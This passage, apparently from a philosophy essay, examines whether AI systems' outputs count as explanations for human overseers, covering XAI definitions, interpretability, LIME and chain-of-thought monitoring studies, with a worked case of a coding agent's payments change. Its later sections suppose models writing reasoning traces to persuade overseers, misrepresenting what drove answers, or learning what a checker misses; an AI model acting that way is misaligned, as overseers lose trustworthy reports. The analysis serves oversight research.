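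Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, report a related study that also included false accounts. They recruited 297 people online and analysed 683 responses to short stories about the origin of life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts. Participants rated how much they agreed that an account was an explanation, from −3 to +3. The researchers told them they would separately rate how *good* an explanation it was, so that they wouldn't mark an account down just for being poor. These are some of the average ratings.

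| The account in the story | Fewer than five college science courses | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and the scientist understands the matter through it | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Understood in the same way, but later shown to be false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Only beings with better memory and attention could follow it | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| A text too complex for anyone to follow | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| A text about properties too exotic for anyone to grasp | −0.86 | −1.10 |

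Among people with less scientific training, the false account and both texts that nobody could follow scored significantly lower than the accurate one. Among those with more training, only the exotic text scored significantly lower. But the study had 22 to 32 responses per type of story, so it could easily have missed other differences.

The paper's title is too strong for these results. An average of −0.7 on a scale that goes down to −3 is mild disagreement, and the responses varied widely. If an explanation plainly had to be intelligible to someone, people would probably have rejected the unintelligible accounts more firmly. The engineer's case differs from the unintelligible ones because her colleague can follow the argument. It is more like the first row, where any specialist in the field who studied the account would understand it. Most non-specialists wouldn't, and people still tended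 to call it an explanation.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo's own experiments are more relevant, because participants judged whether one person had offered *another* an explanation. The experiments used a known asymmetry in how people judge minds. When a chairman approves a plan knowing that it will harm the environment, people tend to say that he harmed it intentionally, but they are less likely to say that he helped it intentionally when he knows the plan will help it. Judgements about what the chairman knew show similar asymmetries. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reasoned that if judgements about explanations show the same asymmetry, they probably depend on judgements about what somebody has in mind.

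In the first experiment, 209 participants showed the asymmetry in their judgements about understanding. In the second, 292 participants read that a vice-president had briefly described how a plan would cause a side effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, they agreed more that he had offered an explanation when the side effect violated a norm (5.80) than when it complied with one (5.46). A statistical analysis suggested that they did so because they thought the chairman understood more when the norm was violated. They showed no significant asymmetry when asked whether an audio recorder had captured the conversation, which has nothing to do with anyone's mind.

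In the third experiment, the stories told 382 participants outright whether the vice-president and the chairman understood why the plan would cause harm. The asymmetry disappeared, as one would expect if understanding had been responsible for it. The average agreement that the vice-president had offered an explanation was:

- 5.70 when both men understood
- 4.78 when only the vice-president, who was speaking, understood
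- 3.93 when only the chairman, who was listening, understood
- 3.08 when neither understood.

The second figure is the closest to case B and is above the scale's midpoint of 4. People lean towards saying that a speaker who understands has offered an explanation even if the listener doesn't understand it, but they are less sure than when the listener does. Overall, the speaker's lack of understanding lowered the ratings by nearly twice as much as the listener's. This surprised Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, because theories that tie explanation to understanding usually emphasise the audience. The result supports Turri and poses a difficulty for anyone who defines explaining by its effect.

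They conclude that ordinary people treat understanding as part of what makes something an explanation. A simpler reading is that people weigh both parties' understanding but require neither. Understanding then looks more like a standard that explanations can meet to different degrees than a requirement for explaining at all. The word "offered" may also have raised agreement, because one can offer something that the other person doesn't receive. In a follow-up with about 1,250 people, agreement averaged 5.43 when the question was whether the vice-president had "offered" an explanation, but 4.78 when it was whether his words "amounted to" one.

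### Can an AI system explain anything?

On Achinstein's account, the coding agent explains the payments change only if it intends the engineer to understand. An agent that rewrites its argument in simpler terms when she says she is lost behaves much like a person who wants her to understand. It may well have that intention if having one consists in being organised to pursue a goal in this way, but this is much less clear if intentions require consciousness.

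In their 2021 paper, Sovrano and Vitali try to avoid the problem. They find Achinstein's notion of intention too abstract to implement in software, so they replace it with answering questions that the user probably has but hasn't asked. They tested this on more than 60 people with three ways of explaining the credit and heart disease systems. The first presented a large amount of fixed information, the second also answered implicit "how" and "why" questions, and the third answered many more kinds of question and let users ask their own. Users did better with explanations that answered more questions, and some of the improvements were statistically significant. This is useful advice for designers, but it doesn't capture intention, because a good list of frequently asked questions also answers what readers want to know and has no intentions.

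Perhaps a person or company explains things *through* the system. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr reports that most philosophers who have written about this favour some version of that view. Green and Michel, for example, hold that a system that generates language performs speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed it. Löhr agrees that this works when somebody orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, since the customer is dealing with Amazon. But suppose a future Alexa, which keeps learning in its owner's home, wrongly says the sun is shining. Löhr thinks Amazon could neither predict nor control this statement, and that it would be inappropriate to hold the company responsible. In that case, either the chatbot is responsible in some extended sense or nobody has asserted anything.

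Löhr's argument relies heavily on the assistant continuing to learn after the sale, so it applies less well to a system that stays the same. But the proxy view has more trouble with explaining than with asserting. The agent's developer has never seen the payments change. At most, it intends in a general way for the agent's explanations to help whoever reads them. This may be enough for Achinstein, but the developer doesn't understand why this change is safe, so it breaks Turri's norm. The company that deploys the agent knows more about its engineers and can set rules for what an explanation must contain. But it can hardly be explaining to the engineer why the change is safe, because it is relying on her to find out whether the change is safe.

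Gaszczyk's norm seems to avoid all this because it concerns only the audience. But Gaszczyk also describes a teacher who reads aloud from a textbook without understanding the subject. Her students may learn from her, but she performs no illocutionary act because she doesn't intend to. The agent is in the same position if neither it nor anyone behind it has the relevant intention. It then produces a text that the engineer may or may not learn to understand something from. This may not matter much for oversight, since we can ask how well a text puts its readers in a position to understand without first deciding whether anyone is explaining anything by it.

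### Cases B and C

Suppose that the agent *can* explain. In case B its argument is correct, but the engineer can't follow one step. On Achinstein's account, the agent explained why the change is safe if it intended her to understand, unless the step was an abbreviation that she couldn't fill in. The explanation also meets Turri's norm, provided that the agent understands the matter itself. This is the main weakness of Turri's account, because the engineer can legitimately complain about an explanation she can't follow if the agent could have made it clearer. Her complaint is justified under Gaszczyk's norm, since the agent explained the change without putting her in a good position to understand it. The same text would be a good explanation for her colleague. If explaining requires that the listener understand, the agent explained nothing to her, or at least didn't explain the step that she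 couldn't follow.

In case C the argument is wrong but convinces her. If the mistake was honest, Achinstein's account doesn't distinguish the agent's act from a correct explanation, because the agent's intention is the same in both. Turri's norm does distinguish them, because the agent didn't understand what happens when the keys expire. On the effect view, case C is a complete success if feeling that one understands is enough, and a failure if real understanding is necessary.

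Gaszczyk's view of case C is harder to determine, because a false explanation can be a proper one. The engineer learns something true about how the database rejects a repeated key on the first day. But she asked why customers will not pay twice, and some of them may, so there is no such fact for her to understand. The argument predicts the wrong result for any retry made after its key has been deleted, so it fails the test of effectiveness on the point she asked about.

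The two explanations therefore fall short of different parts of Gaszczyk's norm. In case B there is something to understand, but the engineer is badly placed to understand it. In case C she can follow everything, but following it doesn't give her the understanding she needs. She can ask the agent to explain the step again in case B, but she has no reason to ask in case C.

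## Does an explanation of an AI system have to be one that people can follow?

Researchers who build explainable AI systems usually treat an explanation as a product, such as a text, a diagram or a list of numbers, rather than as something a speaker does. This lets them avoid asking whether an AI system can intend anything, but they still have to decide whether people must be able to understand the product for it to count as an explanation. Some define an explanation as something that makes people understand, while others require only that it describe the system accurately, even if nobody can follow it.

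### Definitions that include the audience

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, imagine a car's navigation system that is supposed to find the fastest way home. It sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity because it has received a traffic message about an accident on that stretch. The message log contains this reason, but only an engineer could read it. A symbol at the accident site on the map would give the driver the same information. Bohlender and Köhl conclude that the log isn't an explanation for the average driver, but the symbol might be.

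Under one definition, something explains a matter to a target group if and only if processing it makes any representative member of the group understand the matter. This demands more than uptake in Austin's sense, since a driver could grasp every word of a text about a route and still not see why the route makes sense. Feeling that one understands isn't enough, and neither is being able to act. For example, an engineer who receives a finished fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding what was wrong with it.

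The definition sets a threshold, so a text that leaves representative readers just short of understanding does not count as even a weak explanation for them. But understanding comes in degrees, and Bohlender and Köhl let the people who apply the definition in a particular field decide how much is enough.

Bohlender and Köhl include the word "representative" so that one driver who can't read maps doesn't stop the symbol from being an explanation for drivers. In the payments example, a typical database engineer would know the setting that the reviewing engineer has never used, so the agent's argument is an explanation for database engineers, but perhaps not for people who approve payments changes. The reviewing engineer may belong to both groups, so whoever chooses the target group can decide whether the agent has met the definition. Even if the agent has met it, she may still be unable to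 follow the argument.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger propose a weaker requirement in *In Terms of Explainability* (August 2026). Three of the four earlier definitions they compare require an explanation to make its subject understandable, interpretable or understood. They prefer the fourth, which requires only that an explanation contribute to understanding. Their own version adds that it does so for a representative of a target group, in a particular context and with a particular goal. They argue that a single piece of information rarely tells people everything they need, and that explaining is usually an exchange that continues until they have it.

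A contribution can be large or small, so an argument can explain a lot or a little, as long as it meets a very low minimum. The engineer follows most of the agent's argument, and the part she follows helps her, so the argument counts as an explanation for readers like her even though she still doesn't understand why the change is safe. The minimum may be too low to be useful, because almost any relevant fact contributes something. Leue and colleagues also propose defining an explanation as something that must be good, and therefore correct. That would rule out convincing mistakes like the one in case C, but it would also make "a bad explanation" a contradiction in terms, which is strange for a definition that otherwise allows for degrees.

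### Páez's case for starting from understanding

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should work out what it is for someone to understand an AI system before they try to explain one. Páez gives three reasons:

- Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. Páez thinks that nobody can give a true account of why a deep neural network produced a particular output, because nobody can trace the causes through its layers. Understanding tolerates some falsehood.
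- The people who use AI systems differ. A doctor or a parole officer is never going to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, yet AI researchers often build explanations that suit themselves.
- Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and this depends on a person's goals, resources and aversion to risk. Two people can receive the same explanation and reasonably decide differently.

The second reason is the strongest. The third shows that an explanation isn't enough for trust, but understanding isn't enough either, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The first is controversial because it depends on what a true account of a network would have to contain.

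In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez treats understanding as success in using what one knows. Someone who understands a system can say what it would have done if things had been different, and may be able to fix it, improve it or even game it. This is a good test for an overseer because she can demonstrate these abilities. Páez adds that once we focus on understanding, it is largely irrelevant whether we call the ways of achieving it "explanations". That may be true for people who design the tools, but a company whose rules require an explanation still has to say what counts as one.

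### Can complexity stop something being an explanation?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that an explanation doesn't have to be one that people can follow. They begin with Hempel's model, in which we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. For example, a steel bearing rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet near it. A much longer account could include the distance to the magnet, the friction of the surface and detailed laws of force and motion. It would be harder to follow, but we could still deduce the bearing's movement from the laws and facts in it, so on Hempel's model it would still be an explanation.

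The paper makes the same argument about explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. Its conclusion, which it calls the "indefeasibility thesis", is that making an explanation more complex doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. Complexity can make an explanation worse or prevent people from understanding it, but both are separate from whether the phenomenon can be explained.

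Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a neural network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical testing, the network matched expert assessments 90% of the time. To explain one classification, they would list every weight in the network's 18 layers, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable category. Hardly anyone could learn from this list why a particular mammogram was classified as dense, and they accept that it may be a bad explanation. In their view, what AI researchers call interpretability means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

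They also point out that, even if nobody can understand something without having an explanation of it, it is a common mistake to infer that someone who fails to understand it has no explanation. This is correct, but it only removes a bad argument against their thesis. Bohlender and Köhl build their requirement into their definition of an explanation, rather than inferring it from that premise, because they think the purpose of explaining a system is to make up for somebody's lack of understanding.

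Páez replies that the thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever caused the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was, and false if it means a true text that people can always provide. Páez argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings of the weights would make equally accurate networks. This is unconvincing, because someone who has this network's file can read its weights even if other networks would do equally well. A customer who can only reach the network over the internet can't read them, but that is because the weights are kept secret, not because they are complex.

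Páez's better objection is that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes a single artefact. This weakens the claim that Hempel's model fits neural networks, but it has less force against the version that cites mechanisms, since one can describe the mechanism of a particular clock. Páez denies that a network contains a real mechanism, arguing that it is mathematical and its "signals" are only numbers. But if researchers change one of those numbers while the network is running, the output changes in ways they can measure, which is much of what people expect of a cause.

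Suppose the network calls one mammogram dense because of the tissue and another because of a mark left by the scanner. The same list of weights, with the numbers for each image, would explain both. That information includes the difference between the two cases, but a person who asks why the network called the second mammogram dense wants someone to point it out. So the list may not answer her question, even if its complexity doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

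Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, also uses "explanation" for accurate accounts that nobody can follow. Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of very advanced AI systems will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. In one example, a lender's network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. Reporting all hundred with their weights would help nobody, but reporting only the two most important would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. Yampolskiy bases the general argument on data compression. There are fewer short strings of symbols than long ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Likewise, some decisions will have no shorter description that keeps everything.

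The mathematics is right, but it shows only that *some* descriptions can't be shortened. It doesn't show that these include descriptions of the decisions people care about. An overseer also needs only the details that could affect whether she approves. If 95 of the hundred facts could have been different without changing the lender's decision, an account that leaves them out can still be true and may tell her all she needs.

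### Matching what happens inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- They are *model-level*, which means that they concern the network itself and not the software around it.
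- They are *ontic*, meaning that they refer to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
- They are *causal-mechanistic*, so they go step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- They are *falsifiable*, so evidence could show them to be wrong.

None of these conditions involves a reader, and neither does Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness, which has a weaker and a stronger form. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's. An explanation of this kind predicts the activations (the numbers inside the network) at each layer, and researchers can compare these predictions with the real activations on a given set of inputs.

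Suppose a pupil adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and gets 5,050. If someone says she multiplied 50 by 101, his account predicts the right answer, so it is behaviourally faithful. But it isn't explanatorily faithful, because she never multiplied them. The difference matters if she makes a mistake halfway through, since only an account of what she actually did can show where.

Explanatory faithfulness comes in degrees, and a complete copy of the network would be perfectly faithful, so faithfulness can't be all that we want from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation compresses what it explains, as an equation for a pendulum replaces a long table of its positions. But compression isn't enough either, they note, because a zip file is shorter than the original and usually no more enlightening. They want compression that helps people understand, so on their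 account whether an explanation is good depends partly on its audience.

They say that the best explanation depends on what concepts the interpreter already has and what she wants to do. Somebody who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than somebody who wants to make a crude adjustment. They also say that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. On this view, people's abilities affect how useful an explanation is but not whether it is faithful. That division seems better than either making understanding part of the definition or ignoring it.

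*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) expresses a similar division as a formula, in which the complexity of an explanation is the sum of two terms. *Representation complexity* depends only on the model, and reflects how finely one divides it into parts and how complicated each part is. *Interpretation complexity* is the complexity of matching those parts to human concepts. A compact explanation could therefore still be very hard for people to understand, if its few parts don't correspond to any concept people have.

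This has limited relevance to the payments change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people deal with whole AI systems, and a network is only one component of these. A coding agent also has tools, instructions and perhaps several networks working together. A faithful account of one network might explain why it was likely to write a certain word next, but might not explain why the agent as a whole proposed letting two servers retry a charge.

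### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests, is looking for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. People wouldn't have to understand these explanations, or even see them. The center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that finding an explanation people can comprehend is probably "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all. GPT-3, an early language model, has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). An explanation of one regularity in its behaviour might be just as large. A person could not follow an explanation of that size, but a computer could perhaps find it while training the model.

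The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes such an explanation by comparing it with a proof. A proof that a network will behave well has to cover every way its parts could interact, even those that almost certainly make no difference. For a large network, the proof becomes impossibly long or guarantees very little. In a *heuristic explanation*, we instead assume that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but if we treat the digits as random, a tenth is the best guess, and we would revise it if somebody found a pattern.

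The Center measures the quality of these explanations by how surprising the behaviour still is once we have the explanation. It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. It also adds to the total for every detail the explanation has to specify, since otherwise one could explain anything by listing all the results. The best explanation has the lowest total.

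The worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of them. The circuit has two halves, joined at the end by an OR gate, which outputs "true" if either half does.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate, which gives "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
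| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row solves the puzzle. The pattern means that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other, so one of them is always true. People can follow this explanation easily, but that doesn't affect its score. The standard grades explanations by degree, whether or not anyone can understand them, so a computer could score one with billions of details in the same way.

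In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* connected this to a practical goal by saying that an explanation of a model amounts to a "mechanistic estimate" of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the Center's researchers gives a personal account of what "mechanistic" means. Roughly, one must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

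The researcher's example concerns the roughly one billion whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If we check a thousand numbers and their scores add up to 40, ordinary sampling divides 40 by a thousand and estimates 0.04. A mechanistic estimate assumes that the scores are unrelated and balance out, so the scores we checked give no information about the rest. It therefore divides 40 by a billion, which gives almost exactly zero.

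This matters for safety because a model might behave well whenever people test it and badly in some rare situation they never thought of. Sampling any number of ordinary cases would miss this. The Center hopes to watch a network during training, record the structure that forms in it, and use this record to estimate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers could then train the network to reduce the estimate without waiting for a failure. The Center wants to watch the training because a finished network's workings might be so obscure that no feasible analysis could recover them.

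The Center is still a long way from doing this with the models people use. For simple networks with random weights, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. But trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researcher says the Center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using that structure to improve an estimate. *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that have not yet been fully interpreted. As of January 2026, the Center's researchers had tried and failed to fully understand one with 432 parameters.

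It is reasonable to call the result an explanation, because it shows why a network behaves as it does in enough detail to support predictions. But no one is using it to explain the network to another person. An overseer would see the estimate, perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but not the billions of numbers behind it. If she asked why the chance was so low, someone would have to produce a second explanation for her, a process Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation.

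### Explanations that are easy to follow but inaccurate

Many tools for explaining AI systems have the opposite problem. One of the best known is LIME, which explains a single decision by building a simple imitation of the model that made it. Suppose a model has refused someone a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with different salaries or debts, and runs the model on each one. It then finds a simple weighted sum of the application's features that approximately reproduces the model's decisions, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. It reports the features with the largest weights.

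LIME's reports can be very useful. One showed that a model that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. But the simple sum LIME uses doesn't work the way the model does, and it sometimes gives a different answer. Critics therefore call such explanations rationalisations. They say that people who follow one understand the imitation and wrongly believe that they understand the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, says that these explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the model completely would be the model itself.

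Rudin's argument applies to explanations that try to replace the whole model, but not to every simple statement about a model, since a statement can leave out a great deal and still be true. For example, "This model refuses everyone with no income" could be true of a network with a billion parameters. The argument does apply to LIME's report, because the report describes the model as adding up separate contributions when the model doesn't work that way.

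A philosophical defence of LIME compares it to the idealised models that scientists use. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they didn't attract one another. They do, but students who learn the law still come to understand gases better. Idealisations make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors make little difference by setting them to zero, and isolate one pattern from many. For example, one model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so that biologists can concentrate on how returning favours benefits the bats. The defence argues that LIME has all three benefits, so it can give people real understanding even though it misdescribes how the AI model works.

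This is a good answer to the claim that such explanations can't provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular LIME report does. Physicists know when the ideal gas law stops working, whereas a loan officer usually doesn't know how different an application can be from the one explained before the simple sum stops matching the model. People may also learn little from a LIME report because, as Páez notes, the features it picks out for one image don't carry over to similar images and can change when the sampling is repeated.

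Páez still thinks that imitations of this kind are acceptable if they are "true enough". How true they must be depends on the decision, as with the useful falsehoods that Gaszczyk allows teachers. A LIME report that highlights the snow is true enough to show that something is wrong with the wolf detector. But if an applicant narrowly missed getting a loan, what LIME leaves out may have decided the case.

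### Reasoning that models write down

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is often easy to read, and it looks like an explanation of the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work which found that a plausible trace may omit or misrepresent what drove the answer. They also cite Emmons and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning that a model uses to compute its answer from reasoning that only rationalises it.

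Li and colleagues distinguish whether a reasoning trace is faithful from whether a monitor can use it to detect a problem. In one study, they had the model DeepSeek-14B look for security vulnerabilities in 200 pieces of code, then fed its reasoning back to it. They could tell from its activations whether the trace contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. This may not be evidence of faithfulness, because a program that read only the text did about as well. The activations may have just reflected what the model had read.

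So the researchers also suppressed the pattern of activations associated with identifying a vulnerability while the model worked. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This suggests that the model made some use of the step it had written down, though the result is borderline (p = 0.051). It doesn't show that the rest of the trace was accurate.

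Li and colleagues then asked three other language models to judge whether these analyses were correct. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. They classified 42% of the analyses correctly, whereas always saying "correct" would have scored 53%. When Li and colleagues included analyses by two larger models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, the judges unanimously accepted a claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. This couldn't happen, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that the task was hard but possible.

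The other study gave models factual questions with and without a hint from a supposed authority. In a small set of cases, a monitor that read the models' reasoning correctly identified which answers the hint had changed. However, a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. Seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Although the monitor succeeded, nobody knows whether the reasoning faithfully reflected how the models reached their answers.

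The models in these studies are much less capable than the best current ones, so the numbers may not apply to newer models. The two properties would still need separate tests, because a trace could describe exactly what a model did and be too difficult for the overseer to assess, or it could leave out most of what happened and still contain a sentence that reveals a problem.

A reasoning trace also differs from the agent's argument about the payments change, which it wrote for whoever had to approve the change. A model writes its trace before it answers, and each word becomes part of the input for what it writes next. The trace is more like a colleague's scrap paper, which may show you a lot about how she reached her result, although she hasn't told you anything. Alston's condition is that a speaker who tells someone something must aim at that person's understanding, and on that condition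 the trace isn't an attempt to tell the overseer anything. An overseer who can't follow it therefore has evidence that is hard to read, rather than a failed explanation.

Li and colleagues describe a series of steps from a model's internal computation to what its users see. The first text is the raw trace, which the company that provides the model may then summarize, and the last is an explanation written for users. Each text is written more for a reader than the one before. A summary may remove the hesitation and backtracking that would have shown how uncertain the model was, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may be written more for clarity or persuasion than for accuracy. Li and colleagues didn't measure these losses, but the losses are plausible. If they occur, overseers sometimes give up faithfulness for readability, as they do with LIME.

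A model may also come to write its raw trace for a reader. This could happen if a developer rewards traces that human graders like, or if the model learns that overseers read them. Scrap paper is good evidence partly because its author wasn't trying to convince anyone. If a model writes its trace partly for the overseer, she should read it more as she would a colleague's account of his own work, and ask what he might want her to believe.

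## Does an argument that the overseer cannot follow still justify acting on it?

The engineer has to decide whether to approve the payments change, whatever she calls the agent's text. In case B the argument is correct, so there is good support for approving the change. But there is one step she can't follow, so it isn't clear that she can act on that support.

### Having a reason and using it

Epistemologists distinguish propositional from doxastic justification. A claim is *propositionally justified* for someone who has good enough reasons to believe it, even if she doesn't believe it. A belief is *doxastically justified* if she holds it on the basis of good reasons. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors who have both listened carefully to strong evidence that a man is guilty of murder. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because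 of the evidence, and Miss Not because he looks suspicious. Both have good reasons to believe he is guilty, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified.

Turri adds that someone can believe something for good reasons and still not be justified, if she uses those reasons badly. Miss Improper knows about a man's motive, his threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, and concludes from this that he is guilty. But she thinks the evidence is strong only because she read so in her tea leaves, so her belief isn't justified. Neither is the belief of someone who knows two facts that together prove his conclusion, but draws it using a rule that would let him infer anything from any two facts.

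So for Turri, having a justification depends on what a person can do with her reasons. When a claim is propositionally justified for her, it is because she currently has some way of coming to believe it that would make her belief justified. She needn't be able to say why her reasons are good, since small children are justified in believing many things without having the concept of evidence. But she must be able to reason competently from them to the conclusion, and in case B the engineer can't. If the engineer accepted the conclusion without following the opaque step, she would be in much the same position as Miss Improper.

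In case D, if the argument is correct and within the overseer's abilities, she may lack a justification only because she hasn't spent a few minutes reading. *Propositional and Doxastic Justification* suggests that, in one sense of the term, a claim is propositionally justified for someone only if it is reasonably easy for her to form a justified belief in it. Reading the database manual for ten minutes would probably count as easy, but a year of training wouldn't.

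In Case C, the argument is wrong, but she follows it and could defend every step. If she had no reason to suspect that the database deletes its keys, her false belief that the change is safe may well be justified. An engineer who is about to approve a change that lets customers pay twice can therefore be better justified than one who hesitates over a safe change.

### Does her failure to follow the argument defeat anything?

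A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens a belief's support. Epistemologists, following John Pollock, distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test log in which a customer paid twice. An *undercutting* defeater gives grounds to doubt that a reason supports the claim, without suggesting that the claim is false. The engineer would have one if she learned that the agent had relied on the manual for a different version of the database.

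The step that the engineer can't follow never gave her any support, so her failure to follow it isn't an undercutting defeater, which takes away support that a person already has. Similarly, someone who can't read Hungarian doesn't lose a reason when a friend hands her a proof in Hungarian, because the proof never gave her one.

This seems right about the opaque step, but her failure to follow it could also affect her other reasons for accepting the change. Before reading the argument, she already had some confidence in the change from the agent's record and the tests it had passed. She also follows the first half of the argument, about the unique keys. If the agent had stopped there, she might have been convinced. But it goes on to mention that two attempts could arrive at the same instant. She hadn't thought of this problem, and she understands it, but she doesn't understand the solution.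 So she now has a reason to doubt the half she followed, and only the agent's word that the setting takes care of the problem. She is reasonably less confident than she would have been after reading only the first half, even though the whole argument is correct.

Any argument might hide a mistake, including one the overseer thinks she follows. The mere possibility of a mistake in a step she cannot follow should therefore lower her confidence only if mistakes are more common in arguments like this one, which can partly be calculated.

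### Case B in numbers

Suppose the overseer starts out 70% confident that the change is safe. We can picture this as 1,000 similar changes, 700 safe and 300 unsafe. The table shows how many of them are still consistent with what she knows after she learns more.

| What she learns | Safe changes left | Unsafe changes left | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| She can't follow the argument, which happens with 20% of safe and 20% of unsafe changes | 140 | 60 | 70% |
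| She can't follow the argument, which happens with 20% of safe and 40% of unsafe changes | 140 | 120 | About 54% |
| A checker passes the argument; it passes 95% of sound arguments and 1% of unsound ones | 665 | 3 | About 99.5% |
| The same checker rejects the argument | 35 | 297 | About 11% |

The last two rows assume that every safe change comes with a sound argument and every unsafe one with an unsound argument. An unsafe change can't have a sound argument for its safety, but a safe change could easily have an unsound one. If a fifth of the safe changes did, a pass would still leave her more than 99.4% confident.

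If arguments she cannot follow are equally common for safe and unsafe changes, the argument gives her no support, even though it is correct. If they are twice as common for unsafe changes, her failure to follow the argument is evidence *against* the change, a weak rebutting defeater, even though nothing is wrong with the argument. If a checker passes the argument, she has excellent support, although she understands no more than before. Her reason is that a checker with those error rates passed the argument, and she can use that reason competently without knowing anything about the database setting.

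Whether she should stay at 70% or drop to 54% depends on why she can't follow the step. In case B she has never worked with the setting, which would be just as true if the change were unsafe, so 70% seems right. It would be more worrying if a database specialist couldn't follow the step either, or if the agent had written three clear paragraphs and a tangled one where the risk lies, because someone without a good argument often has to write an unclear one. An agent that learns from approvals might also learn that reviewers approve what they can't follow. A company could estimate the ratio from its own records by looking at the arguments attached to changes that later went wrong.

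A good checker makes this much less important. If the argument passes, an overseer who started at 54% instead of 70% still ends up about 99.1% confident. The rate at which unsound arguments pass matters more. If she starts at 70% and that rate is 10% instead of 1%, a pass raises her confidence to about 96%. If the agent has learned what the checker misses, so that half of its unsound arguments pass, her confidence rises to only about 82%.

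How confident she needs to be depends on the stakes. If double charges would cost the company twenty times what it would gain from the change, approving is worthwhile only if she is more than about 95% confident. At 70%, she should refuse or find out more, even if the argument she can't follow is a good one.

### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians have dealt with correct arguments that nobody can follow since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. As *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) describes, any smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration from a fixed list, and a computer verified that none of these configurations can occur in one. The list had 1,834 configurations, and the computer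 ran for over a month. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that there is still no proof of the theorem that a person could check without a computer.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians knew the four-color theorem only in the way scientists know the result of an experiment, because their knowledge depended on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which nobody can establish by pure reasoning. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his view that accepting the theorem means "changing the sense of the underlying concept of 'proof'".

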